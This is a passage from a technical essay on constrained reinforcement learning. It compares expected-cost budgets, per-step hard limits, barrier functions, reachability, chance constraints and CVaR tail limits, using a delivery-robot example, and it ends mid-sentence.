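Suppose the robot can save time in two ways. Pushing through a hedge adds 10 to the reward and does $10 of damage every time. Running a red light adds 11 and does $10,000 of damage once in 1,000 attempts, which also averages $10. If the budget is an average of $1 of damage per trip, the best policy runs the light on one trip in ten and never pushes through the hedge, so a 10% difference in reward is enough to replace frequent minor damage with rare severe damage.

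Errors in the cost estimates make the problem worse. A hundred attempts at running the light have a 90% chance of causing no accident. An algorithm that relied on an accident-free record would estimate the cost as zero and run the light on every trip. An optimiser that compares many risky actions will tend to favour those whose cost it has underestimated.

The budget can also lead the optimiser to randomise, as it did with the two routes. Suppose a safe policy has an expected cost of 0 per episode, a reckless one has an expected cost of 10 and earns more reward, and the budget is 1. The best mixture of the two uses the reckless policy in 10% of episodes. The system selects the reckless policy before each of those episodes begins, even though its expected cost is ten times the budget.

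*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that mixing offers no gain if every step must meet the limit with certainty. When the system takes the risky action, mixing only moves the violation to the next step.

One defence of randomising is that a pedestrian who doesn't know which policy is running faces an expected cost of 1, which meets the constraint. Randomising is harder to defend after an accident, when the explanation for the reckless driving is that the policy was chosen at random. The 2020 blog post gives this concern about accountability as a reason to consider policies that never randomise.

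However, the post shows that such policies can lose as much reward as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Finding the best such policy is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that efficient algorithms can come close.

Banning random choices wouldn't solve the problem. A robot that drives recklessly whenever the parcel number ends in 7 makes no random choices, but it still drives recklessly on about one trip in ten.

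### Clipping the cost at zero

Cancellation by negative costs has a simple repair, which is to replace every cost c by c⁺ = max(c, 0). The trip with 99 careful steps and one collision then has a cost of 9 instead of −0.9. If any positive cost counts as a violation, the expected total of the clipped costs is zero exactly when there are almost surely no violations. The proof takes two lines:

- If P[cₜ ≤ 0] = 1 at every step, then every cₜ⁺ is zero almost surely, so the expected total is zero.
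- If P[cₜ > 0] > 0 at some step, then P[cₜ ≥ ε] > 0 for some ε > 0, and the expected total is at least ε × P[cₜ ≥ ε], which is positive.

The same argument works for any threshold w if the designer uses max(cₜ − w, 0) as the cost. A per-step hard limit is therefore equivalent to an expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero on the excess. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* uses a similar construction, with a penalty of 1 for each step outside the safe set and a budget of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply clipping to language models in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

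The equivalence fails when the budget is positive. Policy B never has a negative cost, so clipping changes nothing, and the policy still passes with a budget of 1. Even with a budget of 0.01 for clipped cost, the robot can have a collision with a cost of 9 once in every 900 trips. Clipping restores the guarantee from Markov's inequality, but it still allows rare failures within the budget and lets low costs from easy starts offset high costs from dangerous ones.

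A budget of zero is difficult to enforce in practice. A clipped cost can't be below zero, so the Lagrange multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. With finitely many states and actions, some finite multiplier is large enough to eliminate every violation that the policy can avoid, but the designer doesn't know its value in advance. If training stops before the multiplier reaches that value, the policy may still have a small positive expected cost, which could come from frequent tiny violations or from a rare disaster.

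## The case for per-step hard limits, and what they require

The argument for a hard limit at every step usually starts from harms that nobody can undo. A robot that uses too much electricity on Monday can make up for it by using less on Tuesday, but it can't undo dropping and breaking a glass. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call such a failure irreversible. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, give blackouts, car crashes and broken machines as further examples. If a robot hits a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000, the other 999 trips do not reduce that person's injury.

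With a positive budget, raising the cost of a crash lowers the allowed frequency of crashes but not to zero, and supporters of hard limits think it should be zero. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plane, for which a 99% chance of landing safely may not be enough. At an airport with 500 landings a day, a 99% chance would mean about five crashes a day.

### When the next step is safe but the car can't stop

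Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at that speed 30 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything, so its cost is zero and it is within any per-step limit. But it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second or more, however hard it brakes. An algorithm that checked only the next step would approve every action until just before the crash, when no available action would meet the limit.

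The designer therefore needs to know the *safe set*, the set of states from which the car can stay within the limit indefinitely. A state here is the car's distance x to the wall and its speed v, and the safe set is every state with x ≥ v²/10. The car needs at least 10 metres at a speed of 10, 40 metres at 20 and 90 metres at 30.

With finitely many states, the designer can find this set by elimination:

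1. Start with every state that is itself within the limit.
2. Remove any state where every action has some chance of leading outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

From each surviving state, at least one action is certain to lead to another surviving state. The calculation depends only on which next states are possible, not how probable they are, so a one-in-a-million skid out of the surviving states rules out an action just as a likely one does.

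### Safety layers and shields

Many methods let the policy propose an action â and then correct it if necessary. A *safety layer* replaces â with the nearest action that a model predicts to be safe:

minimise ‖a − â‖² subject to predicted cost ≤ w

If the predicted cost is linear in the action, say q + g·a, the solution is

a = â − max(0, (q + g·â − w) / ‖g‖²) g

Suppose the delivery robot's action has a forward and a sideways component, with q = 0, g = (3, 4) and a limit of 5. If the policy proposes (1, 1), the predicted cost is 7, so the layer changes the action to (0.76, 0.68), which lowers the predicted cost to 5.

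Zhao and colleagues describe a 2018 method of this kind that learns its model from recorded data. Its guarantee requires the linear model to be right, and they point out that most real systems are not linear. The predicted cost must also measure whether the next state is in the safe set. A layer that only predicts collisions at the next step has the same problem as the car 30 metres from the wall.

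A *shield* blocks actions that could break a rule written in a formal language, such as "never enter the crossing on red". It needs a model of which transitions are possible. If the model includes all of them and the robot starts in the safe set, the robot never breaks the rule.

If the designer has a simulator but no equations, the layer can test candidate actions in the simulator and pick the nearest one that passes. The guarantee then holds only if the simulator is accurate. Recovery RL instead trains a neural network on recorded data to estimate the chance of a violation in the near future. When the estimate is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. Zhao and colleagues note that this method has no guarantee, because the network may fail to recognise an unsafe action.

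### Barrier functions

Let h be a function that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, h = x − v²/10 works. In the 1940s, Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h never decreases at the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present a modern version that applies throughout the set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

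Here α is a positive constant, though the general theory allows other increasing functions of h. The system may approach the edge, but it must approach more slowly the closer it gets. If every state has an available action that satisfies this condition, h is a *control barrier function*.

If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/5. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 metres per second, this gives:

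| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

A filter leaves the policy's action alone if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. The condition never requires more than the brakes can deliver, because h already accounts for their strength. Distance to the wall alone would not work as h, because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only later.

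The designer has to know h and the equations of motion, and the action must enter those equations linearly. Given this, Ames and colleagues show that, under mild smoothness conditions, any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the safe set. Conversely, they prove that if the set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h meets the barrier condition on the set, with a suitable function of h in place of αh.

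Noise and modelling errors can still push a real system out of the set. Ames and colleagues say that the same controllers then drive it back, which helps if a car has drifted over a lane marking but cannot undo a collision. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a slightly larger set. A designer who can bound the disturbance can therefore choose a smaller set, so that the enlarged one is still safe.

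### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

For a complicated machine, the hard part is finding h. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes it. Let m(s) be the margin by which state s meets the limit, such as the distance to the wall. Let V(s) be the largest margin that the system can be sure of keeping from s onwards, if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. In discrete time,

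V(s) = min( m(s), maxₐ minₛ′ V(s′) )

where s′ ranges over every state that could follow action a. The safe set contains the states with V(s) ≥ 0. For the car, V is the distance left when it has braked to a stop, or x − v²/10, which is the same as h.

A filter based on V can let the policy do anything inside the safe set and take over only at the edge. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2018 framework that combines reachability with any learning algorithm but still needs approximate knowledge of the equations of motion. The guarantee covers every disturbance within the bounds the designer assumed. If the designer assumed full braking but a wet road reduces deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking 40 metres from the wall hits it at about 9 metres per second.

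The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, and a machine with six needs a trillion.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

With a limit on total cost, the threshold for each step is the remaining budget, and discounting changes how to calculate it. Let d be the budget and γ the discount factor, with the first step counting in full. Before step t, the unspent budget is

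bₜ = d − (c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵗ⁻²cₜ₋₁)

A cost at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ of its size, so the largest cost the robot can afford at that step is zₜ = bₜ / γᵗ⁻¹. The step reduces the unspent budget by γᵗ⁻¹cₜ. Dividing what is left by γᵗ gives

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ, with z₁ = d

Without discounting, this is simple subtraction. With γ = 0.99, an untouched budget grows by about 1% per step.

Costs are never negative, so once the remaining budget z falls below zero, it stays there. Checking cₜ ≤ zₜ at every step is therefore enough to enforce the limit on total cost.

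Sootla and colleagues add z to the state and replace the reward with a large penalty at every step where z is negative. This changes only the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. The budget is the starting value of z, so one policy can learn to handle many budgets. The designer needs no model of the environment, but the robot must observe the cost of every step.

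Sootla and colleagues prove that when the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy also solves the problem with an almost-sure limit, provided that some policy can avoid the penalty with certainty. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the optimal policy again weighs reward against an average penalty. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 to the reward but, once in 10,000 trips, puts the robot over budget with 50 steps left. With a penalty of 200 per step, the expected penalty is 50 × 200 / 10,000 = 1, less than the 2 gained, so the best policy takes the shortcut.

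A larger penalty would rule out this shortcut, but Sootla and colleagues found that very large penalties led to more violations, probably for numerical reasons. They prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, but we can infer little from this about any particular penalty.

The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, varies the budget during training to reduce them, but says that some are unavoidable when costs are rare and unknown. InferenceGuard, a method for language models, also tracks a remaining budget.

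### How the constraint types relate

Wachi and colleagues use the same recursion to relate the seven formulations in their survey. They say that one type of constraint can be transformed into another if, for every constraint of the first type, there is one of the second type that exactly the same policies satisfy. They state three main results:

- Almost-sure per-step limits with thresholds that vary over time cover both a fixed per-step hard limit and an almost-sure limit on the total.
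- Limits on the expected cost of each step, again with varying thresholds, cover both an expected-cost constraint on the total and a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states.
- Limits of this second kind can also stand in for a chance constraint on the whole episode, but they are stricter. This follows from the union bound.

In the second result, Wachi and colleagues rewrite an expected-cost constraint as a constraint at each step by setting the threshold at step t to the *expected* remaining budget, which depends on the policy. Fixed thresholds can't express the same constraint. Suppose an episode has two steps and the expected total cost must be at most 1. One policy has a cost of 1 and then 0, and another has a cost of 0 and then 1. Both are within budget, so fixed thresholds would have to allow a cost of 1 at each step. They would then also allow a policy with a cost of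 1 at both steps, which exceeds the budget.

The same three policies show that no fixed thresholds can reproduce an almost-sure limit on the total. Under such a limit, however, the robot can track its remaining budget and adjust the threshold at each step. Under an expected-cost constraint, the expected remaining budget is an average over all possible episodes, so the robot can't observe it during a single episode. Rewriting the constraint with an adjustable threshold also adds no protection. When policy B reaches the crossing, its expected remaining budget and the expected cost of the step are both 1, so the step is allowed.

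In their table, Wachi and colleagues group OptLayer, an earlier method, with State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization among the per-step methods that limit only an expectation.

### Noise and the first episode

Some systems can't meet a hard limit with certainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system whose state at each step is pure Gaussian noise. Such noise has no maximum size, so the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set. If the chance of leaving is one in a million at each step, the chance of leaving at least once in a million steps is 63%. At ten steps a second, a million steps take about 28 hours.

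Curi and colleagues therefore aim for a chance constraint, under which the system stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Their filter uses a backup policy and a set of dynamics models that fit the data. At each step, it picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the backup policy's expected future cost below a threshold under every model in the set. The guarantee requires the set to contain the true dynamics with high probability. If costs can be negative, the threshold may have to be lower, because negative future costs could otherwise cancel out the cost of a state that is already unsafe.

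Defenders of hard limits can reply that real disturbances are bounded, since no gust of wind is infinitely strong, but assuming a wider bound shrinks the safe set. If the brakes might slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at 20 metres per second rises from 40 to 67 metres. If they might fail completely, the car isn't in the safe set at any speed. The guarantee "with probability one" therefore depends on the designer's assumptions, and the certificate doesn't include the chance that they're wrong.

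A system also needs prior knowledge to stay safe during training, because in an unknown environment it can't recognise an unsafe action before trying it. Shi and colleagues therefore assume that the system starts with a known safe way to complete an episode, and argue that without this no algorithm can be safe in its first episode.

They also assume that the system is given a list of the states that can follow each action, though not how likely they are. The system may avoid a good action forever if the list includes an unsafe state that can't follow it, and may end up in an unsafe state if the list leaves out one that can. Given both kinds of knowledge, their algorithm gradually tries actions beyond the known safe ones, adding a safety margin to its cost estimates. The reward it loses while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

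Zhao and colleagues describe a similar method from 2017, which starts with a policy that is safe in a small region. It collects data where its model's predictions are least certain and expands the region as the model improves. In a simulation, it learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall. According to Zhao and colleagues, stronger guarantees generally require more knowledge of the system. Such knowledge is hard to obtain for complicated machines such as humanoid robots.

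### Computational hardness

An *anytime constraint* almost surely keeps the running total cost within budget throughout the episode. If costs are never negative, this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the final total. The two differ when costs can be negative, such as when a robot recharges. For example, a robot with a 10-unit battery might need 12 units to reach a charger, where it would get 5 back. Its net total of 7 is within budget, but it would run out of power on the way.

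*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. The proof uses the knapsack problem. At each step, the system can take or leave an item with a given value and weight, and the total weight must not exceed the budget.

With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard. Suppose a robot has two batteries and must run each of its jobs on one or the other. If each battery holds exactly half the energy that the jobs need in total, assigning the jobs means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known NP-hard problem. Expected-cost constraints avoid this difficulty because the linear programme can handle several at once.

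These are worst-case results. If costs are in whole cents and the budget is one dollar, a robot that stays within budget has only 101 possible remaining balances, so tracking the balance makes the problem at most 101 times as large. The paper proves that this approach is efficient whenever the number of constraints is fixed and the costs need few digits. With many digits, almost every sequence of actions can give a different total, and the exact method took about a minute for an episode of just 15 steps.

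The paper's approximation algorithm avoids most of this work by rounding the costs. It finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy within budget, though the policy it finds may exceed the budget by a small amount ε. In a test with 100 steps, the algorithm took about two seconds.

If the budget is strict, the designer can run the algorithm with a budget of d − ε. The policy then stays within d, but its reward is only guaranteed to match the best achievable with the smaller budget, which can be much lower. If the only route to the customer includes a bump that costs exactly one dollar, delivery is impossible with a budget of 99 cents.

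*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends this kind of approximation to expected-cost, chance and almost-sure constraints, and combinations of them. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs are not too large. The result is mainly theoretical, because even for a single constraint the bound on running time grows with the seventh power of the episode length (doubling the length multiplies the bound by 128).

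One advantage of anytime constraints over average limits is that an optimal policy never needs to randomise. If a random policy always stays within budget, then every action it might take does too, and the system can take the best one. A designer can therefore avoid random choices for accountability without losing reward.

### The price of caution

A hard limit applies regardless of probability, so it can restrict an agent heavily to guard against unlikely dangers. Suppose a pedestrian standing by the road 5 metres ahead could step out at any moment. To guarantee that it can stop in time, the car in the earlier example must drive no faster than about 7 metres per second (25 km/h), even with instant reactions. An expected-cost constraint could allow a higher speed, because pedestrians rarely step out. Many towns allow 50 km/h on such streets, although the car would need about 19 metres to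 stop from that speed. This suggests that people don't apply hard limits to all irreversible harms.

Correcting actions can also make learning harder. Zhao and colleagues point out that a safety layer distorts the reward signal, because the reward reflects the corrected action rather than the one the policy proposed. Methods that instead gradually expand a known safe region can't discover high rewards outside it.

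A per-step limit can also be too loose, as it was for policy C, which does $4 of damage at every step. A designer can add a limit on the total, so that each step may cost at most $5 or the remaining budget, whichever is smaller. With a budget of $50, the robot could scrape the wall for 12 steps and would then have only $2 left, so it would have to move away. Even so, 10,000 trips at $50 each would do $500,000 of damage, so the company may also need a budget for the whole fleet.

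## The case for limiting the tail of the cost distribution

Towns that allow 50 km/h on streets with pedestrians accept some chance of a serious accident, but few people would say that only the average damage matters. A tail limit is a compromise between forbidding bad outcomes entirely and limiting only their average cost. It allows bad outcomes with a small probability but limits how likely or how severe they may be.

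A policy can meet such a limit even when the damage it can cause has no maximum. If the damage on each trip follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1, it exceeds $4.61 on only 1% of trips and averages $5.61 on those trips.

### Chance constraints and value at risk

Let C be the total cost of an episode. A *chance constraint* is

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

A chance constraint requires the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold ℓ to be at most ε. Policy B does $1,000 of damage in one episode out of 1,000 and none in the others, so if ℓ is 5, it exceeds the threshold with a probability of 0.1%. It satisfies the constraint if ε is 1% and violates it if ε is 0.05%.

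*Value at risk* (VaR) expresses the same idea as an amount of cost:

VaR = min{ z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − ε }

The 99% VaR is the smallest cost that at most 1% of episodes exceed. Policy B has a 99% VaR of 0 because 99.9% of its episodes have zero cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that requiring VaR to be at most ℓ is equivalent to the chance constraint.

Neither measure depends on the size of the excess. If policy B's accident cost $1 million instead of $1,000, its 99% VaR would still be 0 and its probability of exceeding 5 would still be 0.001. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends VaR for problems with a well-defined failure, such as a collision, and points out that it does not measure costs beyond its level. A chance constraint can also encourage recklessness after a failure. Once a robot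 has done $6 of damage, further damage doesn't make the episode count as any worse, so the constraint gives it no reason to avoid scraping along the wall for the rest of the trip if that earns more reward.

Some chance constraints restrict states instead of total cost, as in the earlier example of a system with Gaussian noise. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, considers such a constraint. Wachi and colleagues say these constraints are quite hard to solve directly and that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

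### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes:

CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − ε to 1

Here q(u) is the VaR at level u. The worst ten of policy B's 1,000 episodes consist of one accident and nine harmless trips, so its 99% CVaR is 1,000 / 10 = 100. Other levels give very different numbers:

| Level | Worst fraction | VaR of policy B | CVaR of policy B |
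|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 0 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the fraction is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, which is 1 for policy B. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost. A limit on CVaR therefore ranges from an expected-cost constraint to an almost-sure limit, depending on the fraction the designer chooses.

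A limit of 5 on the 99% CVaR allows policy A, whose CVaR is 1, and rules out policy B, whereas a budget for average damage doesn't separate them. A designer could also keep the 99% CVaR at or below 5 by limiting the average cost to 0.05, since costs are never negative and CVaR can't exceed the average divided by ε. But that limit would also rule out policy A, which causes only a dollar's worth of wear. A tail limit also rules out the mixture that runs a reckless policy in one episode in ten, because the mixture's average cost is 1 but its 90% CVaR is 10.

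A limit of ℓ on CVaR implies the chance constraint with the same ℓ and ε, because the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes can't be lower than the cost of the mildest one. However, CVaR still averages within the tail, so a policy that does $100 of damage in ten of 1,000 episodes has the same 99% CVaR as policy B, even though policy B's worst accident is ten times as bad. Only a stricter level, such as 99.9%, distinguishes the two policies.

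Authors also use the name CVaR for different quantities. Tetteh and Fleming write CVaR₀.₁ for the worst 10%, which Chow and colleagues would write CVaR₀.₉. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies one constraint to the worst steps instead of the worst episodes. Policy B has one costly step in 100,000, so without discounting its 99% CVaR over steps is only 1.

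*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses "CVaR" for a limit on the expected excess over the budget, E[(C − d)⁺] ≤ β. With d = 5, policy B's expected excess is 0.995. This measure depends on severity, but it averages over all episodes, including the harmless ones. The paper's method penalises only episodes that exceed the budget. The designer sets the penalty weight and can't choose β directly.

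### Weighting the whole distribution

*Spectral risk measures* avoid a sharp cut-off between the tail and everything else. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form:

R = ∫ q(u) φ(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The measure is a weighted average of outcomes sorted from mildest to worst. The weights φ(u) are never negative, integrate to 1, and never fall as u rises, so worse outcomes count at least as much as milder ones. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of 100 on the worst 1% with zero elsewhere gives the 99% CVaR.

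The weights matter as much as the level. If φ(u) = 2u, policy A has a risk of 1 and policy B has a risk of about 2, which is a small difference for such different policies. If half the weight is on the mean and half on the 99.9% CVaR, policy A still has a risk of 1, but policy B has a risk of 500.5.

*First-order stochastic dominance* needs no weights. A cost C dominates a reference cost R if

P(C > x) ≤ P(R > x) for every x

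C is no more likely than R to exceed any given threshold. This is equivalent to a chance constraint at every threshold, so every VaR, CVaR and spectral risk measure of C is at most the same measure of R.

A company might require its robot to dominate a human courier, meaning that the robot must be no more likely than the courier to exceed any given amount of damage on a trip. Suppose the courier's damage exceeds $5 on one trip in 500 and $500 on one trip in 5,000. Policy B passes at $5, because it exceeds that amount on only one trip in 1,000, but it fails at $500, because it exceeds that amount more often than the courier does. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, a training method for language models, uses a dominance constraint.

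Dominance often can't rank two policies. If policy A is more likely than policy B to exceed 50 cents but less likely to exceed $5, neither dominates the other. How much safety a dominance constraint provides also depends on the reference, because a policy can dominate a terrible driver and still be dangerous.

### Training under a CVaR limit

CVaR looks hard to optimise, because the set of worst episodes changes with the policy. The *Rockafellar–Uryasev form* removes this difficulty:

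CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / ε }

The variable η is a trial cut-off. Raising it by a dollar adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(C > η) / ε from the second. These changes cancel when the probability of exceeding η is ε, so setting η to the VaR minimizes the sum. For policy B with ε = 1%, a cut-off of 0 gives 0 + 1 / 0.01 = 100, which is the CVaR, and a cut-off of 10 gives 10 + 0.99 / 0.01 = 109.

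For any fixed η, the only expectation left is the average excess over η. The designer can therefore treat the excess as an ordinary cost at the end of the episode, if the state includes the cost so far. Chow and colleagues cite earlier proofs that some optimal policy depends only on the current step, the current state and this running total.

Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
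2. Raise η if more than a fraction ε of the episodes cost more than η, and otherwise lower it.
3. Adjust the policy to earn more reward and reduce the excess over η, with a penalty weight λ on the excess.
4. Update λ as in the Lagrangian method, using the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

The cut-off changes fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve.

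The third step uses an estimate of how CVaR changes with the policy's parameters:

gradient of CVaR ≈ (1 / εN) Σ (Cᵢ − η)⁺ gᵢ

N is the number of episodes, and gᵢ is the direction in parameter space that makes the actions of episode i more likely. Moving against this gradient makes the actions in costly episodes less likely, in proportion to each episode's excess. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) introduced a sampling estimator for this gradient and used it to train a cautious Tetris player.

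### How few episodes inform the estimate

In a batch of 1,000 episodes, only the ten in the worst 1% contribute to the gradient. This small sample is a bigger problem with policy B, whose estimated 99% CVaR is 0 in about 37% of such batches, 100 in another 37%, and 200 or more in the remaining 26%. When a batch has no accident, the update includes no information about the crossing.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* derives how this noise grows. The variance of a CVaR estimate, divided by the square of the true value, is of order 1/(εN) under regularity conditions that policy B does not meet. For a direct count of violations, the same ratio is of order 1/(pN), where p is the policy's actual probability of a violation, so the violation rate becomes harder to estimate as the policy becomes safer.

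The worst episodes can also be uninformative early in training. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls one such problem *blindness to success*. In a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one, an agent sometimes reached the goal by the long path, but those episodes were not among the worst, so it did not learn from them. After the tenth update, no episode contributed to learning. The remedy is to train on a large fraction of episodes at first and gradually reduce it to the target fraction.

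Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, explain why the CVaR gradient can vanish. It weights each bad episode by its distance from the cut-off, so if all the worst episodes are equally bad, every weight is zero. Their method adds a second gradient, for quantiles in the tail, that can use data from every episode. In their version of the maze, each update used 20 episodes, and CVaR covered the worst 10%, or two episodes. The ordinary CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while theirs quickly settled on the safe path.

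Quantile limits have their own weakness. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) points out that a small error in estimated probabilities can move outcomes across the chosen level and change the result substantially. For example, Policy B's 99.9% VaR is 0 if the probability of an accident is exactly 0.001, but 1,000 if it is 0.00101.

*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses different rates for raising and lowering the penalty weight. During training, the measured quantile does not vary evenly around its limit, which can leave the weight too high and the policy too cautious. With different rates, the policy can recover sooner.

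*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* avoids counting rare episodes. It uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, which every episode helps to estimate, and *Cantelli's inequality*:

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), for μ below ℓ

To keep this bound at or below 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. In three simulated tasks with a 2% threshold, the resulting policies exceeded the limit in 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6% of episodes on average. This safety margin reduced reward. In the first task, the method's reward was 81, compared with 203 for a version of CPO that counted violations directly and exceeded the limit in 3% of episodes.

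### Heavy tails

All of these estimates become less reliable when the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are common enough to make up much of the total. The simplest model is the *Pareto law*:

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1

A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, doubling the threshold always halves the probability, so damage above $2 million is half as common as damage above $1 million. For α above 1, the mean is α / (α − 1), and CVaR is VaR times the same factor.

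| α | Mean | Variance | 99% VaR | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 100 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 21.5 | 64.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

The mean is infinite at α = 1 because damage between 1 and 10 contributes 2.3 to it, damage between 10 and 100 contributes another 2.3, and so on. For smaller α, each tenfold range contributes more than the one before.

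For α between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but a typical sample average falls below it. With α = 1.1, the true mean is 11, and the worst 0.1% of outcomes, those above about 530, account for 53% of it. A sample of 1,000 outcomes has a 37% chance of including none of these, and samples without them average about 5. A few samples include an enormous outcome and average far more than 11. These offset the low averages over many samples, but that doesn't help someone who has only one sample.

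The consequences differ between constraints:

- **Expected cost:** with α at or below 1, a policy breaks every budget, yet any test produces a finite average that may be within budget. With α between 1 and 2, tests usually make the policy look safer than it is.
- **Chance constraints and VaR:** these stay finite for every α and are much easier to estimate, but they leave out the severity of the outcomes that make the mean infinite.
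- **CVaR and spectral measures:** these are infinite whenever the mean is. When α is only slightly above 1, they are finite but depend mostly on outcomes that few tests include.
- **Stochastic dominance:** this compares probabilities, so it works for every α. However, a test gives little evidence about thresholds above the worst outcome it includes.
- **Cantelli's inequality:** this needs a finite variance, so α must be above 2.
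- **Almost-sure limits:** no Pareto cost can meet one, because it has no maximum.

Real damage has a maximum, so its true mean is finite, but the calculated mean and CVaR can depend heavily on the maximum assumed. With α = 1, capping damage at $1 million gives a mean of 14.8 and a 99% CVaR of about 1,020. Raising the cap to $1 billion increases these to 21.7 and about 1,710, while the 99% VaR stays at 100. Limiting CVaR therefore requires an assumption about the largest possible accident.

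Assuming a normal distribution can be much worse. In one of the Cantelli paper's tasks, the limit was typically about six standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would understate the rate of violations by a factor of about two million.

### Learning from less extreme outcomes

*Extreme value theory* offers a way to estimate the far tail from more data. For many distributions, the excess over a high threshold u approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

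P(C − u > y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β and the shape ξ come from the data. For the Pareto law, ξ = 1/α, so CVaR is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance only if ξ is below 1/2. The estimated CVaR is then

CVaR ≈ u + β / (1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1) / ξ], where s = P(C > u) / ε

If the threshold u marks the worst 10% of 1,000 episodes, the estimate of the 99% CVaR uses 100 episodes instead of ten. But the designer has to assume that costs beyond the data follow the fitted curve. Lowering u provides more data but makes the approximation less accurate.

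*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) applied this idea to the predicted value of each action. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) used it to train whole policies, but the method had to re-estimate the risk after changing each parameter separately.

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) made the estimate differentiable, so that one calculation gives the gradient for every weight in a neural network. They trained networks to protect the seller of a stock option against sudden price jumps, minimising the 99.9% CVaR of the loss. On 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths, the new method and the standard CVaR estimate gave the same average loss. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs,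 the new method reduced the average loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114 to 84. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In an earlier comparison, the two methods had also ended up with similar 99.9% CVaR.

Their way of fitting the tail has a blind spot. It estimates the shape as

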